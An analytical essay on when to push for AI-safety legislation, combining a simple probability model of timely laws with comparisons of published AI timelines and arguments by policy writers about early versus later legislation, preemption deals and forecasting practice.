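Whether to push for a law this session or prepare a better one for later depends mostly on the deadline, the date after which a law would come too late to prevent the harm it addresses. If the deadline is probably within five years, passing a law early is very valuable, even if waiting would produce a better one. If it may be twenty years away, advocates have time to lose a few sessions, and the quality of the law matters more. Nobody knows the deadline, though, and published forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive differ by more than twenty years.

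### How likely is useful action in time?

For each future year, take the chance that a law first passes in that year. Multiply it by the chance that the law works, and then by the chance that the deadline falls after the law has taken effect. Adding up the results for all the years gives the chance of useful action in time:

*P* = Σₜ *f*ₜ × *q* × Pr(*D* ≥ *t* + *k*)

Here *f*ₜ is the chance that a law first passes in year *t*, *q* is the share of laws that work, *D* is the deadline year, and *k* is the number of years a law needs to take effect. If *h*ₜ is the chance that a law passes in year *t* given that none has passed before, then *f*ₜ = *h*ₜ × (1 − *h*₁) × … × (1 − *h*ₜ₋₁).

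Suppose, for illustration, that a law has a 10% chance of passing in each of years 1 and 2, and a 20% chance in each of years 3 to 10, perhaps because a new president takes office. A law passed in year *t* helps only if the deadline is in year *t* + 2 or later, and half of all laws work.

| Year a law first passes | Chance of that | Chance it is in time, deadline in years 1–5 | Chance it is in time, deadline in years 1–20 |
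|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 60% | 90% |
| 2 | 9% | 40% | 85% |
| 3 | 16% | 20% | 80% |
| 4 | 13% | 0% | 75% |
| 5 to 10 | 38% in total | 0% | 70%, falling to 45% |

If the deadline is equally likely to fall in any of the first five years, the chance of useful action in time is (0.10 × 0.6 + 0.09 × 0.4 + 0.162 × 0.2) × 0.5, or 6.4%. If it is equally likely to fall in any of the first twenty, the same calculation gives 31.3%. The chance that some law passes within ten years is 86% in both cases, so a forecaster who estimated only that chance would miss the difference.

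### What would raise that chance the most?

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The last column is for someone who thinks the five-year and twenty-year cases are equally likely.

| Change | Deadline in years 1–5 | Deadline in years 1–20 | Even odds of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 31.3% | 18.8% |
| Double the chance of a law in years 1 and 2, to 20% a year | 10.5% | 33.9% | 22.2% |
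| Raise the share of laws that work from 50% to 60% | 7.7% | 37.5% | 22.6% |
| Make laws take effect a year sooner | 11.2% | 33.4% | 22.3% |

Passing laws early matters more when the deadline is near, because later laws mostly come too late to help. In the five-year case, laws passed in years 1 and 2 account for three-quarters of the chance of success. In the twenty-year case, they account for about a quarter, and many of the laws an early push would produce would have passed a little later anyway.

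Better quality increases the result by a fifth in both cases, because it applies to every law no matter when it passes. That adds 1.3 percentage points to 6.4% and 6.3 points to 31.3%. Someone choosing between early passage and better quality should prefer early passage if they give the five-year case a weight of more than about 56%.

With a near deadline, cutting one year from the wait before a law takes effect (the last row) does slightly more good than doubling the chance of passing it in the first two years. The audits in Illinois's SB 315 start 18 months after the governor signed it, so advocates might gain more by negotiating for earlier start dates than by pushing for one more bill.

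The same calculation shows how much quality an advocate could give up for speed. Suppose a rushed campaign doubles the chance of a law in years 1 and 2 but makes laws passed in those years less likely to work. In the five-year case, the campaign is worthwhile if more than 28% of those early laws work. In the twenty-year case, the threshold rises to 42%.

### What does the sum leave out?

The sum counts only the first law, as though a bad law always blocked a better one. That is too pessimistic about laws that agencies or legislatures can revise. In the twenty-year case, if officials repaired a third of the failed laws before the deadline, the chance of success would rise from 31.3% to 41.7%, more than any change in the table would achieve. The sum is also too optimistic in one respect, because it leaves out the harm that a weak federal law could do by stopping states from acting.

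It also treats the deadline and the chance of a law as unrelated. Fast progress in AI would bring the deadline closer, but it might frighten legislators into acting sooner, which would make the five-year result too low. If only a catastrophe would move them, the law would come just after the deadline, and the result would be too high.

Finally, there may be no single deadline. A law that came too late to prevent an AI-assisted biological attack could still reduce the risk of losing control of a later model. Peter Barnett argues that governments could lose, in stages, their ability to restrain AI. If so, a law might become less useful over several years rather than useless overnight.

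### How far apart are published timelines?

Timelines are estimates of when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, publishes some of the shortest. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a survey of a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events.

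| Published | Forecaster | What has to exist | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AI Futures | Superintelligence | 2034 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | AI that a company would keep over all its software engineers | Mid-2028 |
| June 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical job | 2050 |
| June 2026 | The institute's superforecasters | The same | 2047 |
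| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | AI that a company would prefer to its best human AI researchers | 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | AI Futures | The same as in August | Likely in 2027 |
| November 2026 | AI Futures | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

The institute's dates assume that this kind of AI arrives before 2100. Its panel gave that an 80% chance, so a forecast without the assumption would have even later dates.

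Different definitions explain some of the gap, but not all of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND, describes a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Yet AI Futures and the institute use fairly similar white-collar milestones, and AI Futures thinks its milestone may well arrive before 2028, while the institute's midpoint is around 2050.

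AI Futures has also changed its mind quickly. In January, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the group had just pushed its dates back by about three years, and quoted Kokotajlo saying that progress was somewhat slower than in the group's earlier scenario. By April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) had moved their dates earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, with Kokotajlo's median for automated coding going from late 2029 to mid-2028. They had concluded that the length of task AI could complete was doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the length of task he thought full coding automation would require from three years of human work to one.

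The timelines became only slightly shorter in August (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). The November forecast changed much more, mainly in response to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it historically had, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used this estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of that by November.

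There are reasons to discount the November forecast. METR itself thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors. Their date also assumes no deliberate slowdown, which many of the proposed laws are meant to bring about. But several simpler methods in the same post, such as extrapolating Anthropic's figures on the share of its research done by AI, gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

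Forecasters with longer timelines have a worse recent record. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Sarma and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt in which superforecasters also underestimated progress on AI benchmarks by the widest margin. This record is a reason to move towards the shorter timelines but not to adopt them outright, because predicting benchmark scores a year ahead is a different skill from predicting when AI can do every office job.

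These dates aren't deadlines for legislation, because the harm could come earlier or later. A model could help someone make a biological weapon before any AI could run a company, and a superhuman AI researcher might not cause a catastrophe immediately. But the forecasts are far enough apart to lead to opposite advice. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in December 2027, its main regulations would be due in mid-2028, and AI Futures expects AI to be better than people at AI research by then. If the institute's dates are right, Congress could fail to pass a law for a decade and still have time to pass one.

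### What can advocates do when governments aren't interested?

The British policy specialist Jess Whittlestone wrote *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* after the February 2025 summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance said he wasn't there to talk about AI safety. Whittlestone recommends that advocates make better arguments to officials and the public, and look for policies that reduce AI risk and serve goals a government already has. At the same time, they should write proposals that can't pass yet, so that the text is ready when interest returns.

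Her examples of policies with two purposes are AI-assisted vaccine development, government teams that test AI models, and plans for responding to a severe cyberattack. A minister who cares only about growth or national security could support all three. She insists that the second purpose must be real, because officials will stop trusting advocates who invent one.

In the sum above, persuasion raises the yearly chance of a law, and prepared texts should make a later law better and quicker to apply. Policies with two purposes don't depend on raising that chance, so they are attractive under short timelines. Companies also tend not to oppose them strongly. But it is hard to think of a reason, apart from AI risk, for a growth-minded minister to give an agency the power to shut down a profitable model.

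The bigger problem is that the efforts can interfere with each other. A campaign telling voters that AI might kill them could make it harder for a quieter group to work with a government that wants more AI. Whittlestone says different organisations should coordinate, since any one of them would be unlikely to succeed at doing everything. But officials may not distinguish between groups that have the same donors and fears.

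Persuasion is also hard for reasons that better arguments won't fix. In an essay shared in *Difficulties of Eschatological policy making* (Noosphere89, 2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark imagines a senior official who is worrying about a war in Europe, prices and terrorist plots when a young expert announces that something like a god will arrive in two years. If the official acts and nothing happens, hardly anyone will know whether the action helped. The expert will call the action the minimum needed and ask for more. Clark's account explains why sensible officials often take steps that look far too small to people who expect a catastrophe, though he isn't excusing inaction.

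A commenter on the essay argued that opinion can change fast, because staying at home to avoid Covid went from sounding crazy to being the consensus in about two weeks. This example supports having proposals ready, but it helps less in deciding how much to spend on them, because a government might never become that interested in AI risk, or might become interested too late.

### Does legislating early do harm?

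Anton Leicht, who thinks public attention can damage AI policy, argued earlier that some attempts to legislate came too soon. *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) reviewed the two years after ChatGPT's release and found several drawbacks to these attempts.

One risk of acting now is that advocates lose credibility. To justify strict rules on future systems, they have to describe dangers that don't exist yet, and officials remember the frightening scenario better than the qualifications. Leicht says some officials came away thinking that AI-designed pathogens were a more urgent danger than the evidence then justified. When later studies found limited risk from the models of the time, advocates who had relied on that example lost credibility they would need for later, better-founded warnings.

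Early rules also burden companies immediately, while the benefits come later, if at all. Companies have to do paperwork this year to prevent a harm that might come in five years, so nobody's life visibly improves. Opponents of a failed bill also learn how to work together. Leicht expected the coalition that had fought California's SB 1047 to reassemble quickly against the next safety bill, with its arguments already tested.

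He thought advocates should have spent the period building institutions such as the AI safety institutes, which provoke less opposition and could give credible advice once the risks were clearer. The American institute supports his case because it survived the change of president, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, while Biden's executive order on AI did not.

Leicht's prediction about California has held up less well. SB 53 grew out of SB 1047's defeat, and he wrote in a later essay that the new bill's natural opponents "ultimately shrugged and accepted" it. So an early defeat can lead to a weaker law being passed, as well as to better-organised opponents.

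The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, argued in 2025 against waiting. It urged Congress to pass its model bill at once, though it thought a crisis might be needed first. It argued that waiting doesn't avoid serious opposition, which appears whenever someone introduces a serious bill. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon already had 299 federal lobbyists between them in 2024, so at least one would surely notice such a bill. Waiting also wouldn't make advocates more skilful, because people learn politics by doing it. The group thought the field put too much of its effort into research, with about three people researching AI policy for every one promoting it.

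Its schedule explains its urgency. A bill introduced in May 2025 with massive support might produce working regulations by October 2027. Without such support, advocates might need three years to build it, and the rules would not affect companies until about 2030.

The group's cost-benefit argument is weaker than its argument about time. It valued a 0.1% chance of saving a billion people at $1 trillion, counting each life at $1 million, and compared that with about $1 billion a year in costs to the industry. The same arithmetic would justify almost any rule that someone claimed had a 0.1% chance of working, including rules that contradict each other. It also doesn't show whether this bill would reduce the risk by that much, which is the point in dispute.

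Leicht accepts that his argument is less persuasive if AI becomes dangerous suddenly, with no smaller accidents to warn governments. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much time is left to act. A damaged reputation matters more over twenty years, when it could make many later laws less likely, than over five, when there are few later laws to affect.

### Should advocates trade state laws for federal ones?

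In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, written before the midterms, Leicht proposed a bargain between people who want safety rules and people who want faster development. Congress would override a fairly broad range of state AI laws and in return pass narrow but strong rules for frontier developers. He thought both sides understood the technology better than the politicians and campaigners who would soon take over the debate, and that both would lose influence if they spent their money fighting each other.

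He said that writing California's SB 53 into federal law wouldn't be enough for the safety side, so the deal would need at least light testing before release or some minimal regulation of whole companies. In return, safety advocates would have to keep unrelated demands about jobs or children out of the bill. He wanted negotiations to begin in private, because a group seen bargaining with the industry would lose allies if the deal collapsed.

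The draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 resembled this bargain. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), it would have required large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months. The draft would also have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $300 million over three years. The audit duties and the broadest limits on states would have expired together after three years unless Congress renewed them, so neither side could have kept what it gained after the other side's gains expired.

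The main reason to reject such a deal is that it would trade the states' current and future frontier laws for federal rules that a hostile administration could choose not to enforce. It would also give up more than it would have when Leicht wrote. Lau and colleagues count 30 Democratic governors after the November elections, the party's first majority since 2011, so a frontier law could now pass in more states.

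The election result also seems to favour those who waited. Trahan's November outline has no ceiling, so it is better for the safety side than anything on offer in June. Leicht could fairly reply that it is only an outline and is less likely to pass. A federal law with a ceiling that expires in three years might still have been the better choice for someone who expects a deadline within five.

### When will the next good opportunity come?

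Leicht (2026), in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, predicted early in the year that Congress would do little before the midterms. He expected a brief opportunity when the new Congress convened, because few members would still be content to do nothing, and thought it would end as the presidential primary campaigns began in late 2027. Candidates who want to campaign on an issue have a reason to leave it unsettled until then. If he is right, Congress will take up the next annual defence bill, the one most likely to carry a safety law, just as compromise gets harder.

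He also thought the president would probably sign whatever bill emerged, since vetoing a rare agreement on AI would embarrass Vance as a presidential candidate. That is more optimistic than Trump's record suggests, but it is a reason to think a law is more likely in 2027 than in 2028.

Leicht warns that governments rarely write good laws at the moments when they are most likely to pass one. He proposes improving the bills that will advance anyway. For example, a child-safety bill could require tests for deception and flattery in chatbots, which might also teach regulators something about deception in more powerful models. This could produce useful testing methods, but a rule for chatbots that children use would not cover a model that a company keeps for its own research.

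### Is it better to work on companies?

Before the EU passed its AI Act, effective altruists, who try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, were already debating whether to rely on governments at all. Some thought it very unlikely that a company could build advanced AI without governments directing the work. Others preferred to work on how AI companies govern themselves. They thought governments act boldly only on subjects that few voters notice, and that once a subject becomes prominent, politicians do the least that will satisfy voters and the main interest groups.

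Work on companies fits short timelines well, since a company can change its practices within weeks, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in. But the company can reverse those changes just as quickly, and a careful company may lose customers to a careless one. This work could reduce the risk while a law is pending, and it might produce safety practices that a law later requires.

### Which policies make sense on any timeline?

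Sarma and colleagues recommend giving priority to investments that are useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as technical experts in government, the ability to test models, systems for tracking progress and forums for international coordination. They contrast these with policies that make sense only on particular timelines, such as strict near-term safety requirements if timelines are short, or waiting to see how AI affects jobs if they are longer. Language models wrote most of the first draft of their review, with human researchers directing, checking and revising it.

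The timing of a policy should depend on the evidence it needs. Security rules should respond to what a model can do in tests before its release, and should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. Help for displaced workers can wait until jobs are lost, but governments need to set up the programmes beforehand because building them takes years.

They argue for preparing early because building testing laboratories that go unused would do far less harm than leaving a government unprepared for dangerous AI. They also present the opposing case fairly. Premature rules can favour large companies, take money from present problems, and discourage research, with no way to count how much is lost. An appeal to catastrophe can also justify almost any spending on precautions, which is the flaw in the Center for AI Policy's trillion-dollar calculation.

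Investments meant to suit every timeline don't restrict anyone, which may be why they are easier to pass. A government could have excellent experts who correctly identify a dangerous model and still have no legal power over the company that built it. These investments don't fully suit every timeline either, since Sarma and colleagues accept that many of the preparations would not be ready in time under the shortest ones. They work best alongside a binding law that is already drafted.

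The review suggests deciding in advance what would make a government reconsider, such as AI systems that can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help. AI may reach that point soon. In spring 2026, METR measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours. At its estimated growth rate, that would reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, within about ten months. But the review also warns against automatic triggers, because AI has already passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and policy changed little. A trigger is more likely to matter if a law names the official who has to respond and sets a deadline.

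### How should analysts record and update their forecasts?

An analyst should date every forecast. Someone who read only January's news about AI Futures would think the group had become more relaxed, but by November it was calling for an urgent pause. A forecast about legislation should give the date it was made, the date by which the law must pass and the date its duties must begin. It should also state the deadline the analyst assumes, so that readers with different timelines can redo the calculation.

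An analyst should raise their estimate of a bill's chances when it clears a stage required for passage, and raise it more if that stage was harder to clear. If the analyst gave the bill a probability *P* of becoming law and a required vote a probability *s* of succeeding, the bill's chance after clearing that vote is *P*/*s*. A bill with a 35% chance rises to 50% after a vote that was 70% likely to succeed, but only to about 37% after one that was 95% likely. A speech, a new co-sponsor or a promised hearing should usually count for much less.

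Saxena reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a combined floor vote in December. The earlier committee votes on eleven related bills were weak evidence of the Act's chances, because a different committee was handling it. An analyst who raised the odds because of Obernolte's hoped-for timetable would have had to lower them again each time the date slipped.

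An analyst should estimate the chance that a law passes separately from the chance that it helps, because someone who combines them in one number can't tell afterwards which part was wrong. The chance that it helps is harder to estimate because it requires a conditional forecast, such as how many serious AI accidents there will be if Congress requires audits. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found them significantly worse at conditional ones.

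Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead an analyst about a law's effects. Congress is most likely to pass a strict law after a disaster, when AI is already causing harm, so a good forecaster might expect more accidents in a future with the law than in one without it. That wouldn't mean the law had caused them. The analyst needs to estimate how many accidents there would be with and without the law if everything else, including the AI systems, were the same.
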